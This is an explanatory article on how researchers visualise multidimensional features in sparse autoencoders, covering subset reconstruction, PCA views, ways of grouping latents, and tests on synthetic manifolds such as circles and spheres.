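# Visualising the geometry of multidimensional features in sparse autoencoders

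## Why one concept can occupy several latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations (internal numbers) of a larger one, hoping to break them into parts that a person can interpret. Each part, called a latent, represents a single direction. Some concepts do not fit a single direction. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, and colours lie on a curved surface. The SAE then uses several latents for one concept, and inspecting any one of them does not reveal the overall shape. To see it, researchers pick a group of latents, reconstruct the activations from that group alone, and plot the result. The plotted shape may come from the model, but it may also come from the autoencoder, the choice of latents or the angle of view, and a reader needs other evidence to tell which.

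### Activations and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, this list has 768 entries, so each token becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space.

Individual neurons are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as only a few properties are present at once.

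An SAE is a way of recovering those directions. Given an activation x, it first computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry z_i is the activation value of one latent, the basic unit of the SAE. Each latent also has a decoder direction d_i, a vector of length one, and the SAE rebuilds the activation by adding these up:

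x̂ = Σ z_i d_i + c

with c a fixed bias vector. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The squared distance on the left measures the reconstruction error. The sum on the right is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the latents' total activation, and a larger λ allows more reconstruction error in exchange for sparser activations. The decoder directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the z_i and lengthening the vectors, without making the activations sparser. Some SAEs instead penalise the number of active latents, or allow only a fixed number to be active at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

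Papers often call a latent a "feature", which is confusing when several latents represent one property of the input. It helps to keep "feature" for the property that the network represents.

### When a direction is too little

The simplest way to read an SAE is to assume that each concept has one latent and that z_i gives the concept's strength. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this as the field's initial hope, with magnitude along a direction corresponding to something like intensity or confidence. This reading works well enough in many cases, such as the latents Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script and for base64, a way of writing data as text. On this reading, a concept is a ray, a half-line that starts at zero.

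Weekdays fit badly on a ray. If Monday is at 1 and Sunday at 7, these neighbouring days are at opposite ends, and Sunday is represented as a stronger version of Monday. Seven perpendicular directions would fix this but lose the order, since every day would be equally far from every other. A circle keeps all neighbouring days close, including Sunday and Monday. It requires a plane, with day number k at the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 2πk/7.

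Colours need even more dimensions, because hue is circular and lightness varies separately. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that colours in Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B lie along a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue and lightness as its coordinates. A curved, low-dimensional set like this is called a manifold.

A feature is called multidimensional if its shape needs more than one dimension to contain it. A circle is one-dimensional as a curve, because a single angle specifies any point on it, but it counts as a two-dimensional feature because it only fits in a plane. The 768 dimensions of the whole activation don't affect this count.

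### Multidimensional and still linear

Much interpretability research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions that add together. Whether a circular feature contradicts this hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, and the literature was unclear about that for a while.

Chris Olah responded to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) with a note, edited by Adam Jermyn, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He acknowledged that his team's earlier definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity requires that when two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors, and that when a feature becomes more intense, its vector gets longer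 without changing direction.

A circle can satisfy both conditions. As the feature's intensity varies, each point on the circle traces a ray from zero, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a circle. Olah thought mathematical linearity was the claim that mattered. Most existing methods could handle multidimensional features after small changes, but if linearity failed, even basic questions would reopen, such as how to think about a network's weights.

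Engels and colleagues agreed with the distinction. They explained that their features are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, such as a plane, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

By contrast, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) reported a nonlinear code. Their networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can store several concepts in the same subspace at different orders of magnitude, somewhat like the successive digits of a decimal number. They call this an "onion representation". An SAE adds up fixed directions, but any direction through the onion crosses several layers, so none isolates a concept. The weekday circle is a milder problem because ordinary decoder directions can span its plane, although it takes more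 than one.

### From a suggestion to a hypothesis

The idea of a feature manifold predates the weekday circle. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah and Josh Batson considered a vision network in which about ten neurons each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations. Two neurons could have represented the orientation, one holding the sine of the angle and the other the cosine. They described their toy experiments on why the network uses more than two as extremely preliminary.

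Later that year, Bricken and colleagues found something similar in SAEs, where larger SAEs kept splitting the same concept into more latents. An SAE with 512 latents had one for base64 text, an SAE with 4,096 had three, and an SAE with 16,384 had many more. They suggested, but did not test, that features might not have to be one-dimensional, and that higher-dimensional "feature manifolds" could perhaps explain why the splitting continued, since some manifolds have no unique description as a finite list of directions.

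Engels and colleagues gave the idea a definite form, the multidimensional superposition hypothesis. The older hypothesis treats an activation as a sum

x = Σ f_i v_i

in which each f_i is a single number, zero for most inputs, and each v_i is a direction. The new one replaces the number with a short vector and the direction with a matrix:

x = Σ V_i f_i

For weekdays, f_i would be the pair of coordinates on the circle, and the two columns of V_i would span the plane of that circle in the activation space. Different features occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, meaning that the dot product of any unit vector from one with any unit vector from another is at most some small δ in absolute value.

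The hypothesis also requires every f_i to be irreducible, meaning roughly that no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Without this requirement the change would be cosmetic, since two lines can describe a plane. With it, the new hypothesis is stricter than the older one. Engels and colleagues call their evidence for the new hypothesis preliminary, and they leave open whether it is the best description of what models do.

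### Why the penalty favours many latents

Two ReLU latents cannot cover a whole plane, because their values cannot be negative and they therefore reach only the wedge between their decoder directions. Covering a circle around the origin takes either a bias that shifts the whole circle into the wedge or extra latents pointing the opposite way. In both cases, almost every point on the circle needs two active latents.

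Engels and colleagues base their argument on the sparsity penalty. Two latents that span an irreducible two-dimensional feature must both be active to rebuild it. If one could stay at zero whenever the other was active, the feature would split into parts that do not occur together, which would make it reducible. The penalty discourages this joint activity. It is lower when the autoencoder uses many latents, each pointing at its own stretch of the circle and staying at zero elsewhere.

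If n decoder directions are spaced equally around a circle of radius one, and every point on the circle is rebuilt exactly from the two directions nearest to it, the average penalty is λ multiplied by tan(π/n)/(π/n). This penalty falls as n grows.

| Latents on the circle | Average penalty, in units of λ | Largest squared error with only one latent active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
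| 24 | 1.006 | 0.02 |

The penalty cannot fall below 1 for an exact reconstruction, so most of the reduction comes by the eighth latent. The last column matters for SAEs that penalise each active latent or limit how many can be active. With 24 directions, the nearest one is within 7.5 degrees of any point, so using a second latent improves accuracy very little.

Trained SAEs behave much like this on a clean circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with different numbers of latents, including the three sizes in the table, on points from a circle. The latents tiled the circle, each responding to its own arc, and the total loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew. Michaud et al. worry that, because an SAE has a limited number of latents, those used for a common manifold are not available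 for rarer features.

However, this argument assumes that every point lies at the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let that distance vary, their SAEs did not tile the shape, and extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. Real features do vary in intensity, as the cone picture implies. The penalty therefore gives a reason to expect many latents per feature but doesn't guarantee them, so we need to measure how real SAEs divide up a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found that concepts in Llama 3.1 8B were spread over more latents than their dimensions required.

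### Reading latents together

No single latent can display a circle, however the SAE divides it up, because one latent contributes z_i d_i to the reconstruction, which always lies on a straight line. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate the latent will see a piece of the concept and may well describe that piece correctly. In Goodfire's temperature example, one latent is labelled "Cold weather and its effects", while another, at the far end of the same manifold, responds to extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one temperature scale. To see the scale, researchers have to group the latents and plot their combined output.

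That output usually has too many dimensions to plot directly, since twenty latents can span up to twenty dimensions and a plot has only two or three. The standard tool for reducing them is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

The four points (3, 0, 0.1), (−3, 0, 0.1), (0, 2, −0.1) and (0, −2, −0.1) vary most along the first axis, with a variance of 4.5, then along the second, with a variance of 2, and hardly at all along the third, with a variance of 0.01. PCA returns the three axes in that order. Plotting only the first two components keeps 99.8% of the variance and shows a diamond. These axes can be read directly from the coordinates, but in an activation space the diamond would be tilted across hundreds of coordinates. PCA would still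 find its plane.

PCA ranks directions by how much the points vary along them, which may not match what a researcher wants to see. In the weekday plots of Engels and colleagues, the first component is the feature's intensity, and the circle appears in the second and third. Olah warns in the Anthropic update that even when the early components show a clean shape, the later ones may contain more than noise. A model may need to separate neighbouring points more sharply than the simple shape allows, and the apparent noise may be what keeps them at the right distances.

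## How the pictures are made

The standard way to draw a multidimensional feature dates from the discovery of the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues list its four steps on a conference poster: train an SAE, cluster its decoder directions, rebuild the model's activations from one cluster at a time, and examine the results. Each cluster is a latent group, a set of latents that researchers plot together as one candidate feature.

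### From activations to a plot

Starting from a trained SAE, the procedure runs as follows:

```
groups = form_groups(latents)

for each group S in groups:
    points = []
    labels = []

    for each activation x:
        z = ReLU(W x + b)                  # run the whole SAE
        if z_i = 0 for every i in S:
            continue                       # drop this input
        set z_i = 0 for every i not in S
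        r = sum of z_i d_i over all i      # add up what remains
        append r to points
        append the token or label of x to labels

    components = PCA(points)
    choose two components, p and q
    plot points along p and q, coloured by labels
```

The vector r is called the subset reconstruction, and it can also be written as

x̂_S = Σ_{i∈S} z_i d_i

The latents outside the group are set to zero after the encoder has run, so each latent in the group keeps the value it had in the full SAE. The formula leaves out the fixed bias vector c, which would move every point by the same amount and so would be removed when PCA subtracts the average position.

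Dropping inputs that activate no latent in the group matters because a typical group is inactive on most text. If one token in a thousand is a weekday and the group activates only on weekdays, 999 of every 1,000 points would otherwise be at zero. But an input is kept if even one latent in the group is weakly active, so a plot can include tokens that have little to do with the concept.

PCA may return many components, so someone has to choose which two to plot. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues looked at the first four components of each group they inspected and published the planes that showed the circles most clearly. They also tried a more automatic approach, which used numerical tests of irreducibility to score the planes formed by consecutive pairs of the first five components. Choosing a plane because it contains a circle is risky, since the more planes one looks at, the more likely one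 is to find a circle by chance.

Colouring each point by its token adds information that the positions lack, such as whether Monday is next to Tuesday on a ring. Engels and colleagues also coloured some plots by the next token in the text, to see whether a point's position reflected that token. Colour can also show how the SAE divides a shape among its latents. In their drawings of synthetic circles, Michaud and colleagues plotted the decoder directions as arrows and gave each latent a coloured arc to mark where it was active.

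The points can also be analysed without PCA. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, computed the same kind of subset reconstruction for Google's Gemma 2 9B, again keeping only tokens on which at least one latent in the group was active. Levinson then fitted triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts to the points, describing each point as a mixture of a few corners. This method suits a search for features with a few extreme states.

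### Forming a latent group

An SAE with 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs of latents, so researchers need a rule for grouping them. The simplest rules use only the decoder directions. These all have length one, so the dot product of two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers can link every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treat each connected set of latents as a group.

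Engels and colleagues used a variant of this for Mistral 7B, a language model from Mistral AI. They linked each of the SAE's 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and got roughly 2,700 groups of between 2 and 1,000 latents.

Two dissimilar latents can end up in the same group if a chain of links connects them. If seven decoder directions are equally spaced around a circle, neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.62. This is above the threshold, so all seven latents form one group even though some pairs point in almost opposite directions. With five directions, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a similarity of only 0.31, so the threshold separates them all. The method therefore works best when the SAE represents the feature with many latents.

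The threshold also needs to be chosen with some care. When Engels and colleagues varied it, low values merged all the latents into one group and high values left each latent on its own. The weekday group appeared over a fairly stable range in between.

Spectral clustering starts from the same similarities but requires the user to choose the number of groups. It treats the latents as nodes in a weighted graph and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from that graph to give each latent a few coordinates. Strongly connected latents get similar coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then divides them into groups. A single stray link is less likely to merge two groups than it is with a threshold. Engels and colleagues used this method to divide roughly 25,000 GPT-2 latents into 1,000 groups, an average of about 25 per group. The method assigns every latent to a group, including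 those that represent an ordinary one-dimensional feature. They found it difficult to run on the larger Mistral SAE, so they used the simpler graph there.

Levinson used a third method based on decoder directions, k-subspace clustering. It groups directions that fit into the same low-dimensional subspace, whatever the angles between them. He divided 16,384 latents into 512 groups in one run and 768 in another. He also formed random groups of the same sizes and analysed them in the same way, which gives some idea of how often an arbitrary group looks interesting.

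Latents can also belong together without pointing in similar directions. If two perpendicular latents cover a circle between them, their cosine similarity is zero, but both are active on almost every point. This suggests grouping latents by when they are active. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most SAE latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters whose members were active together more often than expected by chance. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, which covers the same work, reports these clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, especially in small SAEs, and says they map out interpretable subspaces.

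Measures of co-activation include conditional co-activation and pointwise mutual information. Suppose two latents are each active on 1% of tokens, and both are active on 0.5%. When one is active, the other is also active half the time, so their conditional co-activation is 0.5. If they were independent, both would be active on only 0.01% of tokens, so they co-activate 50 times as often as expected by chance. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of that ratio.

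The comparison with chance is useful when a latent is active on most tokens. A latent active on 60% of all tokens will also be active on about 60% of the tokens where any unrelated latent is active, so a high rate of co-occurrence is not enough to show that two latents are associated.

Co-activation has the opposite problem when latents tile a manifold, with each one responding to its own region. These latents represent one feature but are rarely active together. To deal with this, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each latent as s_i = 1 if it is active and s_i = −1 if it is not, and makes the probability of a whole pattern proportional to

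exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij describes the direct relationship between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that divide a manifold into separate regions have strongly negative couplings, so Bhalla and colleagues group latents by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign. When they compared methods on three known concepts, the Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts more clearly than decoder similarity did.

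Grouping is easier if the researcher already knows which concept to look for. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT 2 layer 8 residual stream* describes picking the latents that activated strongly on prompts containing days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues started from activations for a known concept and picked the decoder direction that explained the most variance in them. They then subtracted what it explained, picked the best direction for the remainder, and so on. This method chooses latents only by their decoder directions, so it may include one that points in a suitable direction but is rarely active. Starting from a known concept also doesn't help researchers discover concepts that nobody has thought of.

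### Five views of the same feature

Subset reconstruction is one of five common ways to display a feature. The methods differ in what they plot and how much they rely on the SAE.

| View | One point represents | What it keeps | What it discards before plotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA of raw activations | One input | The whole activation | Nothing |
| Subset reconstruction | One input | The part that the SAE assigned to the group | Other latents' contributions and the reconstruction error |
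| Decoder-subspace projection | One input | Everything that lies in the space spanned by the group's decoder directions | Everything perpendicular to that space |
| Latent values as coordinates | One input | Which latents are active, and how strongly | The decoder directions |
| Map of decoder directions | One latent | Similarities between decoder directions | All the activations |

PCA of raw activations doesn't need an SAE, but the plot shows everything that varies between the inputs, so researchers usually design prompts in which little changes apart from the concept being studied. Bhalla and colleagues used 420 prompts that combined a time with a day of the week, and about 900 that asked for the colour matching a hexadecimal code, a way of writing colours as numbers.

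However, it is hard to hold everything else constant. Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", where the activation at "Monday" can also contain information about the number of days. They attributed much of the straight-line structure in their plots to this number.

Subset reconstruction uses the SAE to remove such extra variation. This makes it suitable for searching ordinary text, where each activation mixes many features and nobody has prepared prompts for the concept.

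Decoder-subspace projection uses the group's decoder directions but ignores the latents' values. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions in the group. The projection of an activation x is Px, where

P = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ

Multiplying by P removes any part of x that is perpendicular to all the group's directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The inverse exists only if the directions are linearly independent. If they are not, for instance because seven of them lie in one plane, then P = DD⁺, where D⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists for any matrix.

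The projection isolates the feature less well as the group grows. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activation space, 768 independent directions would span the whole space, and the projection would return x unchanged. Engels and colleagues used a narrower version for Mistral 7B. They took the weekday plane from the second and third principal components of a subset reconstruction, then projected raw activations onto that plane alone. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues compared the first four views in the table and found that the projection matched the shape of the raw activations most closely.

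A researcher can also plot each input at its latent values, using (z_1, z_2, z_3) as coordinates for a group of three. This shows the encoder's output exactly, but it treats all decoder directions as perpendicular, which can change the shape considerably. Suppose three latents point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the SAE reconstructs every point on a circle of radius one from the two nearest directions. In the plot of latent values, the third of the circle between the first two directions becomes an arc from (1, 0, 0) through (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0). The other two thirds become similar arcs in the other two coordinate planes. The plot is still a closed loop with its points in the right order, but it is neither flat nor round, and its distance from the origin varies between 1 and 1.41.

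The last view plots the latents' decoder directions instead of the inputs. It is quick to make because it doesn't require running the model, and PCA works on decoder directions just as it does on activations. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT 2 layer 8 residual stream* reports that, for calendar years, one direction put events, people and ideas in historical order. That direction did not match any principal component of the decoder directions, so someone looking only at PCA plots might have missed it.

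For larger collections of latents, researchers often use UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep similar items close together on a two-dimensional map. Compressing thousands of dimensions into two unavoidably distorts some relationships between latents. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, describes two latents for music albums in Gemma 2 2B that are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view distorts how close they are.

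Yan and colleagues combined UMAP with ball mapper, a method that draws a graph. Given a radius, ball mapper picks some of the latents' decoder directions as centres, until every direction lies within that radius of a centre. The directions within the radius of each centre form a "ball", which becomes one node in the graph. Two nodes are connected if their balls share a direction.

For example, if twelve latents have decoder directions spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, and the radius is 45 degrees, a ball centred at 0 degrees contains the latents at −30, 0 and 30 degrees. The next ball, centred at 60 degrees, contains those at 30, 60 and 90, so the two balls share the latent at 30 degrees. Six balls cover all twelve latents, and the graph is a ring of six nodes. A radius of 20 degrees would give twelve unconnected nodes, and a radius of 180 degrees would give a single node. By default,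 Yan and colleagues choose the starting radius from the distribution of distances between the latents, then shrink it until no node contains more than five latents.

In one of their graphs, a single node contained latents for sugar, honey and bee, linking a region of food latents to a region of animal latents. The tool finds latents for a concept by comparing the concept's name with automatically written descriptions of the latents, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how good those descriptions are.

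A map of decoder directions cannot show whether the activations lie on a ring. If an SAE used only two latents to represent activations that formed a perfect circle, the map would contain just two points. A map with a ring of twelve latents also doesn't show how often each latent is active, or whether the model's activations ever fall between them.

### When reconstruction and projection disagree

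Subset reconstruction and decoder-subspace projection use the same group but can put the same input in different places. A small example shows why. Suppose an SAE has three latents and no bias, with decoder directions

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The group contains the first two latents, and the third is outside it. If the latents have values 1, 1 and 2, and the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, then

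x = 1·d₁ + 1·d₂ + 2·d₃ = (2.2, 1, 1.6)

The subset reconstruction adds only the first two terms, which gives (1, 1, 0), so the point appears at (1, 1) in the group's plane. The projection keeps the first two coordinates of x and puts the point at (2.2, 1). The difference of 1.2 comes entirely from the third latent, which contributes 2 × 0.6 along d₁. If that latent represents an unrelated concept, the shift has nothing to do with the feature.

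More generally, let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then

Px − x̂_S = P(Σ_{j∉S} z_j d_j + c + e)

The projection therefore includes any part of the other latents' contributions, the bias and the reconstruction error that lies in the group's subspace. The bias shifts all the points equally, so it doesn't affect the shape, but the other two terms vary from input to input and may affect it.

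It would be a mistake to conclude that the subset reconstruction is always the cleaner of the two. The same activation can also be written as

(2.2, 1, 1.6) = (2.2, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1.6)

Perhaps the model placed the feature at (2.2, 1) and added something unrelated along the third axis. The SAE has no latent pointing along that axis, so it used d₃ and thereby assigned 1.2 of the feature to a latent outside the group. In this case the projection is right and the subset reconstruction is wrong. The activation is identical in both cases, so we cannot determine from it which happened.

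An encoder can also miss part of a feature. Suppose the activation is (1, 1, 0) but the second latent doesn't activate, so the latents' values are 1, 0 and 0. The subset reconstruction puts the point at (1, 0), while the projection correctly puts it at (1, 1). The missing part is in the reconstruction error, which the projection includes and the subset reconstruction discards. Such failures can be systematic, and then they change the apparent shape of the whole feature instead of moving a few points.

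Both views are therefore worth plotting. If they disagree, the formula is a reason to check which outside latents are active on the affected inputs and how large the reconstruction error is.

### Why the circle is often in components 2 and 3

A simple model of the weekday feature explains why, in the plots by Engels and colleagues, the first principal component shows the feature's strength and the next two show the circle.

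Suppose all seven weekdays share a vector m, which could be read as "this is a weekday". Each day also has its own position on a circle of radius ρ, in a plane perpendicular to m. If s is the strength of the feature on a given input, the reconstructed point is

r = s(m + ρu_θ)

where u_θ is the vector of length one that points to that day's position on the circle. At any fixed strength, the seven days form a ring. As the strength increases, the ring moves away from zero along m and grows wider in proportion, which traces out the cone mentioned earlier.

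If the days are equally common and the strength doesn't depend on the day, the variances that PCA compares are

|m|² Var(s) along m

ρ² E[s²]/2 along each of the two axes of the circle

where Var(s) is the variance of the strength and E[s²] is the average of its square. For example, let |m| = 2 and ρ = 1, and let s be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is 0.33 along m and 0.17 along each axis of the circle. The first component is therefore the feature's strength, with half the total variance, and the circle occupies the second and third.

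Plotting components 1 and 2 shows the cone from the side, as a wedge in which days from opposite sides of the circle can overlap. Plotting components 2 and 3 shows the view along the cone's axis, with each day as a spoke running out from the centre. An input's distance from the centre reflects the strength of the feature, so the plot can look like a filled disc instead of a ring if the strength varies a lot.

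The strength is not always the first component. If it is the same on every input, Var(s) is zero and the circle moves into components 1 and 2. This may be why Engels and colleagues often found circles in the first two components of raw activations, since those plots used prompts with nearly identical wording. The circle also comes first if the shared vector m is short. When strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the strength is the first component only if m is more than 1.41 times as long as the circle's radius.

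Grouping latents by cosine similarity may make a long shared vector more likely. In the example with |m| = 2, decoder directions pointing at the seven days would have similarities between 0.62 and 0.92, so all would pass a threshold of 0.5. Each direction has a positive component along m and latent values cannot be negative, so the latents' contributions along m always add up, while their contributions around the circle can partly cancel.

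## Tests on synthetic data with known shapes

Synthetic data lets researchers check whether a plot shows the correct shape, which they can't do for a feature of a real model because its true shape is unknown. They generate points on a known shape, such as a circle, embed them in a higher-dimensional space, train an SAE on them and compare the resulting plot with the original shape.

### One circle, then two

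Engels and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data before applying it to language models. They first trained SAEs with either two or ten latents on points spread evenly around a circle of radius one. With two latents, both were active on every point, and the bias shifted the circle into the wedge that two non-negative latents can reach. With ten, the bias stayed close to zero, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and each point activated only some of the latents.

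The sparsity penalty favours ten evenly spaced latents over two, because the ten can reconstruct the whole circle exactly with an average total activation of about 1.03, while two latents need an average of at least 2.

Turning all ten directions by the same angle would leave the loss unchanged, so the data doesn't determine where they point. Two SAEs trained on the same circle can end up with different latents and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the known problem that retraining an SAE on the same data often produces different latents. In a plot, the shape traced by the whole group is therefore more trustworthy than the position of any one latent on it.

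The second test used two circles in a ten-dimensional space, one in the plane of the first two coordinates and the other in the plane of the third and fourth. Each data point was equally likely to come from either circle. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 latents and found that every latent still in use pointed almost exactly along one of the two planes. Spectral clustering separated the two sets of latents without error, and the subset reconstructions reproduced both circles almost perfectly.

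So the steps of the procedure work together, but this was an easy test. The planes were perpendicular, and the clustering algorithm was set to find two groups. Every point also contained only one circle, so dropping the inputs that activated no latent in the group was enough to separate the two circles. The test therefore gives little evidence that the procedure can remove other features from the same activation, as subset reconstruction must do on ordinary text.

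### How many latents a shape attracts

Michaud and colleagues study whether common manifolds use up latents by treating training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. If every feature were a single direction, one latent would be enough for each, and a larger SAE would learn rarer features. But an SAE can keep using more latents to represent a circle.

If a circle is present on a tenth of the inputs and λ is 0.1, going from 8 latents to 24 lowers the average loss by about 0.0005, or 0.00003 per extra latent. A latent for a new one-dimensional feature of length one lowers the loss by about 0.9 on inputs where the feature is present. An extra latent therefore lowers the average loss more by refining the circle than by representing any such feature that occurs on fewer than about one input in 30,000.

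Michaud and colleagues express this with two exponents. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. A small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

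With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. This figure comes from calculating the best allocation of latents, not from training an SAE, and it assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature.

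To see what β might be, they trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres of various dimensions. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. That is lower than every value of α they consider, although those values are speculative.

Their SAEs did not tile shapes whose points lay at varying distances from the centre. For these shapes, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, probably because one latent pointing each way along each axis is enough to reach every point. They regard this as the strongest argument against the worry.

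But methods that group latents by similar direction would then miss the feature. On a circle, two latents per dimension gives four latents, with neighbouring directions at right angles, and each neighbouring pair is active together on only a quarter of the circle.

Evidence from real SAEs is mixed. If an SAE had packed many latents onto one manifold, their decoder directions would be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few near-parallel latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and in the one SAE they investigated further, the near-parallel neighbours were latents that never activated. Near-parallel latents were more common in SAEs for InceptionV1, a vision network, but these may be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds use up latents in practice.

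Their spheres also have a simple form. The researchers were unsure what an SAE would do with a feature that needed few coordinates to describe but bent through many dimensions of the activation space. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *The Geometric Wall*. They built 150 synthetic manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, varying the curvature independently of the intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the manifold). They then trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of which could be active at a time.

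Among manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell as the SAE grew, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained in the largest SAE, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. This is probably because any set of active latents spans a flat region, so a surface that bends out of this region leaves an error. A circle does not have this problem because it bends within a plane that a few latents can span. For shapes that bend through many dimensions, a subset reconstruction may lose some of the curvature even when the SAE is large.

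### Forty-eight shapes at once

Bhalla and colleagues built a harder test, in which several shapes are present at once. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. Each kind had six variants, making 48 shapes, each in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make a data point, they chose four shapes at random, took a random point on each, summed the four vectors and added a tiny amount of noise. They rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that none would dominate the loss.

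They generated two million such points to train TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero. Each SAE had 512 latents, and k ranged from 3 to 25.

An SAE captures a manifold, in their terms, if one small group of latents S can reconstruct every point on it:

‖x − Σ_{i∈S} z_i d_i‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold

The group can have at most as many latents as the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle and four for their version of a torus. These latents act as coordinate axes, and the same ones are active across the whole shape.

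The alternative is tiling, which Bhalla and colleagues divide into two forms. In shattering, distant parts of the manifold activate almost entirely separate sets of latents. In dilution, the sets overlap heavily and several latents are largely redundant, but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

They also prove that good reconstruction implies capture under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a flat subspace of q dimensions, which need not pass through zero, and the SAE must contain q latents whose decoder directions span the same dimensions. The absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the SAE must be below 1/(2q − 1). If the SAE then reconstructs the manifold with a small error, those q latents alone reconstruct it with an error of the same order.

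The proof replaces the trained encoder with an ideal one, orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the decoder direction that best matches the activation, finds the best values for all the directions picked so far, and repeats this on the remainder. A trained encoder has to compute every value in one step and may choose worse latents. Matching pursuit can also give a latent a negative value, which a ReLU latent cannot have.

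The limit on similarity is strict, at 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for the torus. An SAE that tiles a circle with seven latents exceeds it, because neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.62. So does any SAE with a group of latents linked by similarities above 0.5, the threshold that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. The theorem therefore identifies a case in which capture is possible, but does not show that training will lead to it.

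To measure capture, Bhalla and colleagues took all the test inputs that contained a given shape and chose n latents whose decoder directions best explained the shape's true contribution m. They reconstructed the contribution from those latents alone, using the values that the SAE had given them, and calculated

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

where m̂ is the reconstruction, m̄ is the average contribution and the sums run over the inputs. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If R² is close to 1 when n equals the number of dimensions that the shape spans, the SAE has captured it. Because the method uses the true answer to choose the latents, it tests whether a good group exists, and not whether anyone could find it in practice.

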